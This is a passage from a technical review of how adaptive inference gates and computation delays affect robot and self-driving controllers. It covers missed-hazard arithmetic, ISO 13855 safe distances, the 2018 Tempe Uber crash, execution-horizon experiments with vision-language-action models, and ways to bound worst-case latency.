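Lu and colleagues base their reaction-time formulas on the same assumption that events arrive at random moments.

The overall risk also depends on how much of the time the car is asleep. If hazards are equally likely at all times, a car that sleeps 80% of the time reacts too late to 0.8 × 37.5% = 30% of them, and one that sleeps 20% of the time reacts too late to 7.5%. This assumes the car reacts in time to every hazard that appears while it is awake, which is generous given the bad case above.

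For this one pedestrian, cutting the sleep to 250 milliseconds would remove the risk, but real hazards vary in how much slack they leave. Suppose the slack is equally likely to be anything from zero to one second. For sleeps of up to a second, the chance of reacting too late to a hazard that appears during the sleep is then half the sleep's length in seconds, or 20% for a 400-millisecond sleep and 10% for a 200-millisecond sleep. In that case, shortening the sleep reduces the risk proportionally but never eliminates it.

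Adaptive gates can also miss more hazards than a fixed schedule with the same average sleep, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long sleep than in a short one. Compare a fixed sleep of 400 milliseconds with a gate that alternates between 100 and 700, which has the same average. With 250 milliseconds of slack, the short sleeps do no harm, but the car detects a hazard too late if it appears in the first 450 milliseconds of a long sleep. Those periods make up 56% of the gate's total sleep time, compared with 37.5% for the fixed schedule. The gate does better than the fixed schedule only if its long sleeps fall when hazards are unusually rare.

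The risk therefore depends on the share of hazards that appear during sleep, which may differ from the share of time spent asleep. Suppose a car sleeps half the time, again for 400 milliseconds at a time with 250 milliseconds of slack. If hazards arrive independently of the gate, the car reacts too late to about 19% of them. If most hazards give a warning and only 10% appear during sleep, the figure falls below 4%. If 90% appear during sleep, because they cluster in situations where the gate's confidence is high, it rises to about 34%.

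A gate probably skips inference somewhat more often when the machine is moving fast. It tends to be confident on a clear, straight road, where cars drive fast, and when a robot arm is crossing free space between a pick and a place, where the arm usually moves fastest. At higher speed, the machine travels further during any delay. The policy is confident because the task is easy at that point, which has little bearing on whether a person is about to reach into the arm's path.

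All these figures also depend on the hazard still being visible when the network next processes a camera frame. A cyclist who comes into view during the sleep may have passed behind a pillar by then.

### Safe distances around a robot arm

Factories make a similar calculation to decide how far from a machine to place a light curtain or laser scanner. The international standard for this is ISO 13855, whose 2010 edition gave the formula

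S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the point of detection and the danger zone, K is a person's approach speed, and T is the time from detection until the machine is safe. C allows for how far part of the body can get past the sensor before triggering it.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) replaced that edition. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the new formula as S = K × T + D_DS + Z. D_DS is the new allowance for reaching past the sensor, and Z covers factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. The new formula still includes K × T, the part that a sleep affects.

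The standard sets K at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for a person's moving arm or hand. Each extra 100 milliseconds of response time therefore adds 160 millimetres to the required distance for someone walking up to the machine. If only the learned controller's own camera detects people, and the robot arm stops 0.3 seconds after a detection, the required distance is 480 millimetres before allowances. If the controller can also sleep for up to 0.4 seconds, the distance rises to 1,120 millimetres, and people can no longer work close to the robot.

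The distance has to be sufficient in the worst case, so the average sleep is of little use in this calculation. Pilz's guide allows engineers to measure T on a new machine and use the highest of ten readings, but with an adaptive gate, all ten could miss the longest sleep. If each reading had a 10% chance of including it, there would be a 35% chance that none of the ten did. Engineers can avoid this problem by calculating T from the longest sleep the software permits.

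For a mobile machine, the 2024 edition adds the distance the machine can travel. If a wheeled robot is moving at 1 metre per second toward someone who is walking toward it, each extra 100 milliseconds of delay adds at least 260 millimetres. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall, or children under 14. The walking speed it assumes would be too low for a home with small children, where a child running at 3 metres per second covers 300 millimetres in 100 milliseconds.

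If a separate safety scanner can stop the arm by itself, the learned controller's sleep adds nothing to T.

### The one-second delay in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a deliberate delay in the car's software, which Uber called action suppression. If an emergency required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a faster build-up of braking than the software allowed, the car held off braking for one second. During that second the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false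 alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. Action suppression then began, with no alert to the operator. The suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour).

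Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when suppression began. At the software's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, it needed nearly 27 metres to stop, so braking within that limit could no longer have prevented the collision. Braking at that rate immediately would still have cut the impact speed to roughly 30 kilometres an hour. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have made the reduction smaller.

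The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable in a system under development. But Uber had also programmed the car not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, not prevent it, and had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber later shortened the suppression period in stages, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 miles per hour.

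The Tempe delay differed from an uncertainty-based sleep. The car's sensors and perception software kept running throughout, and the delay began because the software had detected a hazard. A sleep gate stops computing because the policy is confident, so a hazard can then appear without the controller processing any image of it. The crash shows how dangerous a one-second delay can be at road speed, but not how often a gate would cause one. The perception software changed its classification of the woman so often that a gate measuring its uncertainty might well have kept the controller running.

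## Experiments on whether uncertainty picks the right moment to look again

Robot experiments have begun to show how well uncertainty works as a signal for when to look again, mostly by comparing an adaptive execution horizon with a fixed one.

### The conveyor-belt test

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology ran the most direct test in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, using the VLA π0.5 on tasks in which objects move while the robot works. Two simulated benchmarks were used. On DOM, the robot had to put a moving lemon into a bowl, and on DOMINO, a two-armed robot had to adjust a bottle and place an object in a basket. A real robot arm had three tasks: placing a cylinder in a cup that an operator pulled with a rope, grasping a can that rolled toward it, and picking the red cube out of three on a conveyor belt.

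The belt either stood still or moved at 2.5 or 5 centimetres a second. To compare execution horizons, the researchers put the red cube in three positions at each of the three speeds and ran five trials of each combination, for a total of 45 trials per configuration. Other comparisons on the real robot used 15 to 20 trials per setting.

The policy for the belt predicted 20 actions at a time, or one second of motion. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, it did best when the robot carried out 5 actions before looking again, with a success rate of 71.1%. After 5,000 steps, it did best with 15 actions, at 66.7%. On the fast belt, a cube travels almost 4 centimetres during those 15 actions. The number of actions between looks mattered as much as further training. Reward-based training raised the 1,000-step policy from about 49% to between 64% and 69%, still slightly below the 71.1% it reached without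 that training when the robot looked again after every 5 actions.

The researchers then used entropy to set the horizon of the 5,000-step policy. Their method was Adaptive Action Chunking, the gate from Liang and colleagues that samples 20 plans and measures how much they differ. This gate never beat the best fixed horizon, and it failed on both the stationary and the fast belt. They tested it only with this policy on the conveyor belt. With 45 trials, a success rate near two thirds has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the result is good evidence only against a large benefit.

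Sampling the extra plans doubled the wait for a new action from 0.143 to 0.285 seconds, and the fast belt carries a cube another 7 millimetres during that wait. In successful trials, the adaptive gate and the fixed horizon of 15 both ran the model 12.1 times on average, so they differed in when they looked, not in how many times. The adaptive gate's successful trials were also shorter, at 7.4 seconds against 8.6, but this may only mean that it succeeded in the easier conditions.

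### Why entropy was a poor trigger

The Karlsruhe researchers conclude that entropy "is the wrong trigger here" because it does not measure whether a new image would change the robot's action. Entropy is high when several actions are equally good. For example, a robot with two identical cups in reach may have no preference between them, and another picture will not change that. Entropy is also high in unfamiliar scenes, where a second image is just as unfamiliar as the first. When the policy is confident, entropy is low, even if the belt is about to carry the cube out of reach.

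This explanation fits the fast belt better than the stationary one, where the cube does not move and missed motion cannot cause the failures. The added delay and poor joins between successive plans are more likely causes there, so the test does not fully separate the effects of bad timing from those of measuring uncertainty.

A better gate would estimate how much a new look would help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for language models that carry out long tasks, separating the probability that a task will fail from whether stepping in now would change the outcome. A robot that is certain to drop a cup has a high probability of failure, but looking again is useless unless the policy can produce a better grip. A new image could help a great deal when a robot is moving confidently toward a spot where a person may appear,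 even though its estimated probability of failure is low.

### Uncertainty against fixed and random horizons

Wang and colleagues compared a different uncertainty gate with AutoHorizon, their attention-based method. The gate sampled four plans and ended the horizon at the first step where they differed by more than a threshold. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long manipulation tasks in simulation, the gate succeeded in 68.9% to 79.2% of attempts, depending on the threshold. AutoHorizon succeeded in 92.1% and the best fixed horizon in 91.9%. Even a horizon drawn at random each time, from 1 to 50 actions, succeeded in 83.3%.

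Uncertainty did better than chance on LIBERO-Spatial, whose tasks test whether a robot can tell similar objects apart by their position. The same gate scored between 91.5% and 94.9% there, against 82.8% for random horizons. The comparison is also flawed because the robot carried out the average of the four sampled plans. If two plans pass an obstacle on the left and two on the right, their average runs straight into it. Some of the gate's failures may therefore come from averaging rather than from looking at the wrong time.

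AutoHorizon scored 0.2 percentage points higher than the best fixed horizon on LIBERO-10, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Its practical advantage is that engineers do not have to search for the best fixed horizon, which can require many trial runs for every new task.

*Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026) presents a much smaller policy that predicts what the robot will observe next and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The uncertainty estimate sets the horizon, which is how much of each plan the robot carries out. Lee trained one policy per setting and evaluated it on LIBERO-10. With 200 attempts, each success rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so two ways of setting the horizon would have to differ by roughly 10 points to be distinguishable. Lee did not test how the policy responds to disturbances.

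### Where adaptive timing helped

The best result for uncertainty comes from a robot that had another plan ready. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called VINE. Before it moves, VINE compares several sequences of subgoals and estimates each one's chance of success from successful and failed demonstrations. In one simulated task, the robot had to put an object into a drawer that already contained a box or a can. It could push the obstacle aside, take it out or leave it there. Small differences in contact often decided whether an attempt worked.

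Park and colleagues added a monitor that measures the variance within each chunk of actions. When the variance was high, the system lowered the score of its current plan and switched to the next best one. In one run, the robot began to push a box aside, but the variance became high and it lifted the box onto the table instead. With the monitor, the success rate in drawers with unfamiliar obstacles rose from 67.5% to 74.0%.

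This gain shows that uncertainty can indicate when a robot's own plan is going badly. It is weaker evidence for the value of a new look, since the monitor also changed what the robot was trying to do. Park and colleagues compared the monitor with no replanning, so replanning on a fixed schedule might have worked as well. They also had to calibrate the monitor by hand for the task, and they note that its extra computation limits real-time use.

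A robot can also decide when to look again without measuring uncertainty. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the speed of the planned motion. An arm usually slows down before it grasps, releases or touches something, and a policy trained on demonstrations plans the same slowdowns. PACE calculates the speed at each step of a plan, smooths the result and searches for the first low point that follows a clear rise and fall. The robot carries out the plan up to that point and then looks again. If there is no such point, it carries out the whole plan.

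Nie and colleagues tested PACE on 50 simulated two-armed tasks from the RoboTwin benchmark, with 900 attempts per task. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts, compared with 57.8% for the best of three fixed horizons. They also tested Adaptive Action Chunking and AutoHorizon on the same tasks. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

| Test | What ends the horizon | Adaptive horizon | Best fixed horizon |
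|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, 50 tasks | Planned slowdown | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| RoboTwin, 50 tasks | Differences among 20 sampled plans | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| RoboTwin, 50 tasks | Attention among planned actions | 59.0% | 57.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | Attention among planned actions | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| LIBERO-10 | Differences among 4 sampled plans | 68.9% to 79.2% | 91.9% |

The entropy gate that failed on the conveyor belt outperformed a fixed horizon on RoboTwin by 1.3 points, which is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Many simulators also pause while the policy computes, so the time spent sampling 20 plans doesn't hurt performance there as it can on a real belt, where the cube keeps moving.

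Wang and colleagues searched for the best fixed horizon for the LIBERO-10 set of tasks, while the RoboTwin figure for the best fixed horizon comes from a single horizon of 25 actions for all 50 tasks. A fixed horizon that suits a particular task can still beat PACE. The robot rang a bell in 97.8% of attempts with a fixed horizon of 5, against 91.4% with PACE. It opened a microwave in 60.3% of attempts with a fixed horizon of 50, against 45.0% with PACE.

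The strongest evidence that timing itself matters comes from a comparison in which both robots looked about equally often. For six tasks, Nie and colleagues ran the policy with a fixed horizon equal to PACE's average. PACE did better on all six, by 1.6 to 10.6 percentage points. The largest gain was in placing one object beside another, where PACE reached 54.6% and the fixed horizon reached 44.0%.

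On real robots, PACE raised the average success rate over three tasks from 50.7% to 70.4%, but the baseline robot carried out every plan in full. Nie and colleagues also tried shorter fixed horizons on only one task, where looking again after every 5 actions worked in 87% of attempts and PACE in 88%. PACE needed 84.6% fewer model runs per successful attempt, so its main benefit on that task was saving computation.

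PACE's rule has a safety drawback. The plan for an arm crossing open space may contain no slowdown, and in the RoboTwin tests the robot could then go up to a second without looking again, probably while the arm was moving fast.

### How looking more often can hurt

Looking again too often can reduce success as well as use more computation, so success often rises and then falls as the horizon grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests on real robots, a horizon of 5 actions or fewer made the arm hesitate or stall. In a task that involved placing a Rubik's cube on a plate, a horizon of 5 scored 0 out of 100, while a horizon of 10 scored 81.5.

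One cause is repeated slow starts. The Karlsruhe researchers found that their 5,000-step policy barely moved during the first actions of each plan. If the robot looked again too soon, it saw almost the same scene, predicted the same slow start and kept barely moving. With a horizon of 5, successful trials on the belt took 61 model runs and 15 seconds on average, compared with 12 runs and less than 9 seconds with a horizon of 15.

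The robot also did poorly when it stopped to compute each new plan, succeeding only 20% of the time with a horizon of 10. Methods that computed the next plan while the arm was moving reached 60% to 75%. With these methods, however, the new plan may start some distance from the arm's current position, forcing the arm to jump. ABPolicy, the best method on the belt, fits each new trajectory smoothly to the arm's current motion. Reducing delay alone did not achieve the same success.

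The deeper cause may be that most policies have very little memory. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, trained policies that received only the two most recent camera frames. A person demonstrating a task may pause before inserting a part. A policy can learn to pause from this, but two frames don't show how long the robot has already paused, so the policy may choose to wait again each time it looks. A longer horizon helps because the robot continues past the pause before it looks again.

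To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues wrote two programs that demonstrated how to attach a leg to a table in simulation. The first chose its actions using only the current and previous states, which the policy could also observe. The second added hidden pauses and a varying number of alignment movements. Policies that learned from the first program did best when they looked again after every action, while those that learned from the second, or from people, did best when they took more actions before looking again.

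The failures fit this explanation. Robots with short horizons hovered over the table leg and repeatedly aligned with it without picking it up. In a simulated kitchen, a robot approached a light switch, changed course toward a knob and collided. Looking more often can therefore cause collisions as well as prevent them.

More memory largely removed the problem. With 16 or 20 frames, the policy trained on human demonstrations of the table task did best when it looked again after one or two actions. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the best long-memory policies reached 93.2% using horizons below 4, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. On two real tasks, tipping one pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a small bag, increasing memory from two frames to eight shortened the best horizon from 8 actions to 2.

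Memory is not the only factor, since with just 100 demonstrations even the policy that learned from the simpler program did best with a horizon of 4, probably because small errors led it into situations it had not seen in training. Still, if a robot starts to dither when a designer shortens its blind periods, lengthening the horizon again will hide the problem, while adding memory can solve it and keep the robot responsive.

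Zeng and colleagues point out that smoothing the transition between plans by tying new actions to old ones makes a policy less reactive. The smoothing helps when the old plan was right, but it could delay a change of course if a hand has just appeared in the robot arm's path.

### Short spikes that an average hides

Uncertainty may also look like a poor signal because of how engineers summarise it. In *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether entropy could separate successful runs from failed ones. They used OpenVLA, whose entropy is easy to calculate because the model gives a probability for each of 256 possible values of every part of an action. The usual method averages this entropy over the whole run.

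AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On LIBERO-10, average entropy scored 0.468, slightly worse than chance. Failed runs often had low entropy until just before the failure, so averaging over the run hid the short rise.

Suppose a failed run has an entropy of 1 for 360 steps and 3 for the last 40. Its average is 1.2, so a successful run with a steady entropy of 1.3 would look more uncertain. Tang and colleagues instead average entropy over a short window, slide the window along the run and keep the highest value. With a window of 50 steps, the failed run scores 2.6 and the successful one still scores 1.3.

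Taking the single highest value does not work, because successful runs also contain harmless spikes, for example during small adjustments. Tang and colleagues found that the maximum did even worse than the average. If the successful run in the example had one step with an entropy of 4, the maximum would rank it as riskier than the failed run. With the 50-step window, its score would rise only to about 1.35.

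On LIBERO-10, the sliding window raised the AUROC from 0.468 to 0.699. Giving more weight to moments when the robot's movements changed direction, and to the parts of the action that best predicted failure, raised it to 0.838. The gripper received the highest weight in all four sets of tasks, but in two of them the best settings reduced the weight on changes of direction.

The method works better as a warning that a task is failing than as an alarm for sudden hazards. The best windows covered 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds. In the example, with an alarm threshold of 2, the entropy would have to stay at 3 for 25 steps before the window's average reached the threshold. At 20 steps per second, that takes 1.25 seconds, which is longer than the sleeps the window would have to interrupt. The window also needs a new entropy value at every step, which a sleeping controller does not produce.

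### Measures that would show missed hazards

None of these experiments put a person or a sudden hazard in the robot's path. The Karlsruhe tests used moving objects, but those were the targets of the task. In most of the other tests, the objects stayed still until the robot touched them. The main measure throughout was whether the robot completed its task.

A robot can score well on a task and still behave dangerously. In real-robot tests by Wang and colleagues, arms with horizons of 20 to 40 actions often reached too far or collided with the workspace. Horizons of 20 and 30 still scored 88 and 89 out of 100 on placing a cucumber on a plate.

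The Karlsruhe researchers recommend reporting observation age alongside success. An engineer can measure this age by recording when the camera took each frame and when the robot carried out each action based on it. For safety, the highest age matters more than the average, because it shows how long a hazard could have gone unseen.

Reaction time needs a separate test. Some studies report only the time from sending an image to receiving the first new action, which leaves out the wait for the next image. For the Karlsruhe robot with a horizon of 15, the reported time was 0.143 seconds, but with the wait included, its reaction time could have reached about 0.9 seconds. To measure reaction time in simulation, an engineer can run the same attempt twice with the same random numbers, once with a hazard and once without, and record when the robot's motions first differ. The test should also record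 any contact, the speed at contact and the smallest distance between the robot and the hazard, since a robot can react quickly and still make the wrong move.

Randomly timed hazards can miss the longest sleep, so the engineer should instead trigger the hazard just after the last camera frame before a long sleep, with no earlier sign of it in the scene. Repeating the test at several points in the sleep would show how much time the robot needs to respond safely. Running the same tests with a fixed schedule that has the same average sleep would show whether the adaptive gate makes the robot safer or only saves computation.

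## When the computation finishes late, and how its duration is bounded

A controller that starts a computation on time can still respond too late if the computation takes too long. Engineers therefore give each computation a deadline, the latest time at which its result is still useful. A gate makes this deadline harder to set because some computations then take much longer than others.

### Average and worst-case latency

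Suppose a gate ends the computation early in 80% of calls and runs the full network in the other 20%. The gate takes 5 milliseconds to decide, after which the shortened computation takes 50 milliseconds and the full network takes 300. The mean latency is 5 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 105 milliseconds, compared with 300 without the gate. But the worst case rises from 300 to 305 milliseconds, and the deadline must allow for it. A smaller network that always took 150 milliseconds would have a higher mean latency but about half the worst case.

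The long calls also tend to come when an emergency is more likely, because the gate runs the full network in hard scenes, such as a crowded junction. If 90% of emergencies happen in such scenes, the mean latency in an emergency is 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 50 = 275 milliseconds, nearly three times the overall mean.

Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, reasons for longer about some images than others. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) timed it on a test vehicle's computer using 200 recorded scenes. The median call took 2,014 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% took 3,452 or more. For DriveVA, another driving model on the same computer, those figures were 976 and 981 milliseconds. When the vehicle was parked and the view barely changed, the 95th percentile of Alpamayo-1.5's total delay was only 7% above the median, so differences between scenes probably cause most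 of the spread.

### Driving models under an enforced deadline

Huang and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured planning times for TRIAGE, a procedure for checking whether a publicly available model suits a particular robot or vehicle. On an otherwise idle graphics processor, older specialised driving networks took 63 to 85 milliseconds per plan, while vision-language-action models (VLAs) and world models took between 485 milliseconds and 4.1 seconds.

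The researchers then enforced deadlines in a driving simulator. Whenever a plan was late, the simulated car repeated its last command.

| Model | Median latency | With a 500 ms deadline | With a 200 ms deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 63 ms | Drives as far as before | Drives as far as before |
| SimLingo | 598 ms | Covers 48% to 58% of the route length, collides on 80% to 90% of routes | Never moves |
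| ORION | 1,020 ms | Never leaves the start | Never leaves the start |

Without a deadline, SimLingo collided on 0% to 27% of routes in the same simulated towns, and ORION completed 97% of its route length. The deadline changed only the time at which their plans reached the car. SimLingo probably did more damage than ORION under the deadline because some of its plans arrived in time, so the car could pick up speed before it began repeating old commands. ORION missed all 36,000 of its deadlines and caused no collisions only because the car started from rest. If a model starts missing deadlines when the car is already at speed, repeating the last command keeps the car moving.

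Further training does not solve this problem. Training one network on local data changed its running time by 0.18%, and another model became 13.3% slower because the training method added small components to it.

### Holding a command or tracking a plan

The effect of a late output depends on how the controller uses the previous one. Under command hold, the car keeps its last steering angle and speed until a new command arrives. Under plan tracking, the model outputs a path for the next few seconds, and a simple, fast controller repeatedly compares the car's position with that path and corrects the difference.

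Command hold fails even if nothing around the car changes. For example, a steering angle that is right as the car enters a bend would take it off the road if held all the way through. If the held command produces an acceleration that is wrong by Δa, the car's position is off by ½ × Δa × t² after t seconds. A sideways acceleration error of 2 metres per second squared puts the car 25 centimetres off after half a second, 1 metre off after one second and 4 metres off after two.

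Plan tracking corrects that kind of error, but the path itself still comes from an old image. Huang and colleagues show that the added risk is at most

C × E[‖ξ(now) − ξ(old)‖]

where ξ(now) is the plan the model would make from the current scene, ξ(old) is the plan in use, and C is a constant. The result holds only if the tracking controller makes position errors shrink over time. For one model on recorded turns, plans half a second apart differed by an average of 1.36 metres at the point where they differed most. If a child steps into the road, the difference can be much larger, and the tracking controller will follow the old path accurately toward the child.

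In another simulator test, the researchers froze the camera images in random bursts of up to three seconds while the models kept planning with the car's current speed and position. SimLingo still had no collisions and two other models stayed close to their usual collision rates, but TCP's rate rose from 7% of routes to between 10% and 20%. The researchers conclude that cars tolerate stale images but not stale commands. That conclusion applies to ordinary driving, since the bursts were not timed to hide a new hazard.

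Plan tracking also requires a controller that uses the time and position at which each plan began. The researchers tried adding plan tracking to an existing controller that treated every plan as starting at the car's current position. The first points of a late plan lay behind the car, so the path folded back on itself. The car covered 7% of the route length and collided on every route.

### The test on a real van

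Huang and colleagues also drove an electric van under computer control, with a safety driver ready to take over. The van followed its plans at up to 4 metres per second along a 143-metre route with one right turn. They set a deadline of 1.2 seconds from the capture of the newest image to the finished plan, and rejected any model whose 95th-percentile time exceeded it.

The clearest evidence comes from one model, LTF, whose finished plans the researchers deliberately held back.

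| Added delay | Median age of the image behind the plan | Trips completed | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 s | 5 of 5 | Smooth |
| 0.5 s | 1.59 s | 3 of 3 | Smooth |
| 1.0 s | 2.34 s | 3 of 3 | Jerky steering |
| 2.0 s | 3.88 s | 0 of 2 | Growing swings, left the lane |

Each plan covered four seconds, after which the controller held its last command. With two seconds of added delay, the van spent 44% of the time on an expired plan, holding a command instead of tracking the plan. The van could tolerate images more than two seconds old at this speed, on a quiet road where no one stepped in front of it.

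The two models with the highest benchmark scores, DriveVA and ReCogDrive, both missed the 1.2-second deadline, and neither completed any of its five trips. Three models that met the deadline completed 14 of their 15 trips. Lateness probably does not explain the whole difference, because ReCogDrive missed the deadline by only 4 milliseconds. In an earlier test on another route, DriveVA's images had a median age of 2.26 seconds, and LTF still completed every trip with images slightly older than that.

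Inference was often a small part of the delay, so a limit on inference time covers only part of the reaction time. On hand-driven trips, LTF's plans were ready 0.77 seconds after the first of their three camera images. The van spent 0.63 seconds of that waiting for the last image and 0.06 seconds on inference. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) reports that one robot's model took 62 milliseconds, while the camera added about 50 and the response to a command added 15.

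### Computing while the robot moves

In synchronous inference, the robot stops to wait for each new chunk of actions, while in asynchronous inference it computes the next chunk as it moves and skips the actions in that chunk whose time has already passed.

In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in simulation, with inference time fixed at 200 milliseconds. The robot had to drop a package into a basket moving at 10 centimetres a second. Asynchronous inference raised the success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% with the VLA π0.5, but only from 30% to 32% with another VLA, GR00T N1.7.

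The gain for π0.5 came from continuous motion, not from newer images. If the robot carries out H actions per chunk and inference takes L control steps, the average observation age is (H − 1)/2 + L steps, whether the robot pauses during inference or keeps moving. With H = 5, L = 4 and 50-millisecond steps, that is 300 milliseconds. Continuous motion lets the robot keep up with a moving basket, which it can't do if it pauses, but the robot may also run into something that has just appeared.

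Asynchronous inference works only if the next chunk of actions arrives before the robot runs out of actions from the previous one. In this test, π0.5 predicted 10 actions at a time. The robot skipped four and carried out five, which left one spare action, or 50 milliseconds. If an inference call took more than 250 milliseconds, the robot would run out of planned actions and have to stop or repeat the last one.

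Starting a new inference as soon as the last one ends keeps the images fresher when inference is quick, but uses more computation. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), which covers 43,200 test episodes with four VLAs, reports that overlapping inference with movement trades off accuracy, speed and energy, and that no setting was best for every requirement.

### Computing on another machine

A robot can also send its images to a larger computer and wait for the answer. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports that using a server over Wi-Fi 7 cut total latency, including network delay, to as little as a third of an onboard computer's.

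Wen and colleagues show how this affects a task in which a simulated robot sets a bowl on a plate moving at 7.5 centimetres a second. They used the best settings they found for each computer.

| Where the model runs | Latency | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer (Jetson AGX Thor) | 72.8 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby computer over Wi-Fi 7 | 37.8 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G, limited to 5 calls a second | 42.9 ms | 82.0% |
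| Distant server over a slow connection | 217.9 ms | 41.5% |

The network delays were assumed values, and the simulation held each latency constant. A real wireless link sometimes delays or drops a message, so its worst-case delay may have no upper limit. The robot therefore needs a rule for how long it can safely wait.

A gate can determine which actions need the server. In *Action Deviation-Aware Inference for Low-Latency Wireless Robots*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran a small model on a laptop and a larger one on a server. If an action differed sharply from the average of recent ones, the laptop sent it to the server for checking. In a simulated ball-balancing task, the laptop sent about 60% of actions. Compared with sending every action, this cut average latency by 39.2% and kept 97.2% of the success rate.

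The gate does not improve the worst case, because an action that goes to the server still has to go through the small model, the network and the large model. The paper's claim of better "worst-case performance" is based on a higher speed at the 2.5th percentile, and 2.5% of the measurements were slower than that. A robot that lost its connection could not rely on the small model, which succeeded in only 0.1% of ball-balancing attempts on its own.

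### Switching controllers when time runs out

If a learned controller is sometimes late, a simpler one can take over. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, describe a switch with a clock and a time limit t. In the basic version, it works as follows:

1. The clock starts at zero and the switch waits for an observation.
2. If the observation arrives before t, the learned controller chooses the action.
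3. If the clock reaches t first, the switch selects the alternative controller, for example a set of driving rules.
4. The alternative controller acts on the next observation and stays in charge until a set condition holds, such as a clear road.
5. The clock returns to zero and the cycle begins again.

With a short limit, control passes to the alternative controller often and driving is less smooth, while a long limit may leave that controller too little time. Su and colleagues model the switch mathematically, with set probabilities for delays. Their software searches for limits that meet every safety requirement and best balance goals such as comfort and efficiency.

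The result depends on those probabilities and on how well the model describes the road. In the basic version, the clock covers only the wait for an observation, so a network that received its image on time and then stalled would not trigger the switch. The alternative controller also waits for an observation, so it cannot help if the camera has failed. The framework lets designers add further timers and conditions.

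### Ways to limit the duration

A worst-case execution time is an upper bound on how long a computation can take on given hardware. An engineer can derive one by finding the longest path through the program and adding up the longest time each operation on that path can take. For a controller with a gate, the longest path includes the gate and the full network, even if the full network almost never runs.

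The running time has an upper bound only if the computation has a maximum length. A model that reasons until it reaches a conclusion therefore needs a cap on the length of its reasoning. A model that refines noise into actions usually has a preset number of steps, which makes its running time easier to control. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that such a model took 282.5 milliseconds with ten steps and 147.8 with two. Each step adds about 17 milliseconds, so if a gate varied the number of steps up to a limit of ten, the steps could not add more time than ten steps take.

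An engineer can also reserve the processor for the network during a fixed time slot, for example the first 60 of every 100 milliseconds. Other programs then cannot delay the network, and the network cannot use time set aside for the rest of the control cycle. The network may still need more than 60 milliseconds, so the controller needs a fallback for when the slot ends before the network finishes.

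One solution is a network that can give an answer at any cutoff. An early-exit network can store the answer from each exit and use the latest one when time runs out. A network that refines noise needs a different method, since a half-finished plan still contains noise. According to *vla.cpp* (2026), each step updates the plan X by

X(next) = X + (τ(next) − τ) × v

where τ measures progress from pure noise to a finished plan and v is the direction the network computes. If τ runs from 0 to 1 and time is short at 0.6, the controller could finish with one large step of 0.4. It would have to start that step early enough to complete it before the cutoff.

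An answer that arrives on time may still be bad. In Izzo and colleagues' tests, a shortened VLA could no longer open a faucet. An engineer therefore needs to test the robot with the shortest computation the cutoff allows, in the hard scenes where the cutoff is most likely to matter.

### Why graphics processors are hard to bound

Most large robot models run on a graphics processor (GPU), which performs thousands of operations in parallel. The main processor usually starts each computation and waits for it to finish, so a delay on either processor makes the result late.

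Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Nvidia in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*. They ran small image-recognition networks 50,000 times each, with the controlling program on its own processor core while other programs used the disk and memory. One network had a median time of 0.83 milliseconds, but its slowest call took 98 milliseconds longer than its fastest. A single stall of that length raises the average over 50,000 calls by only 0.002 milliseconds, so it would not be noticeable in the average.

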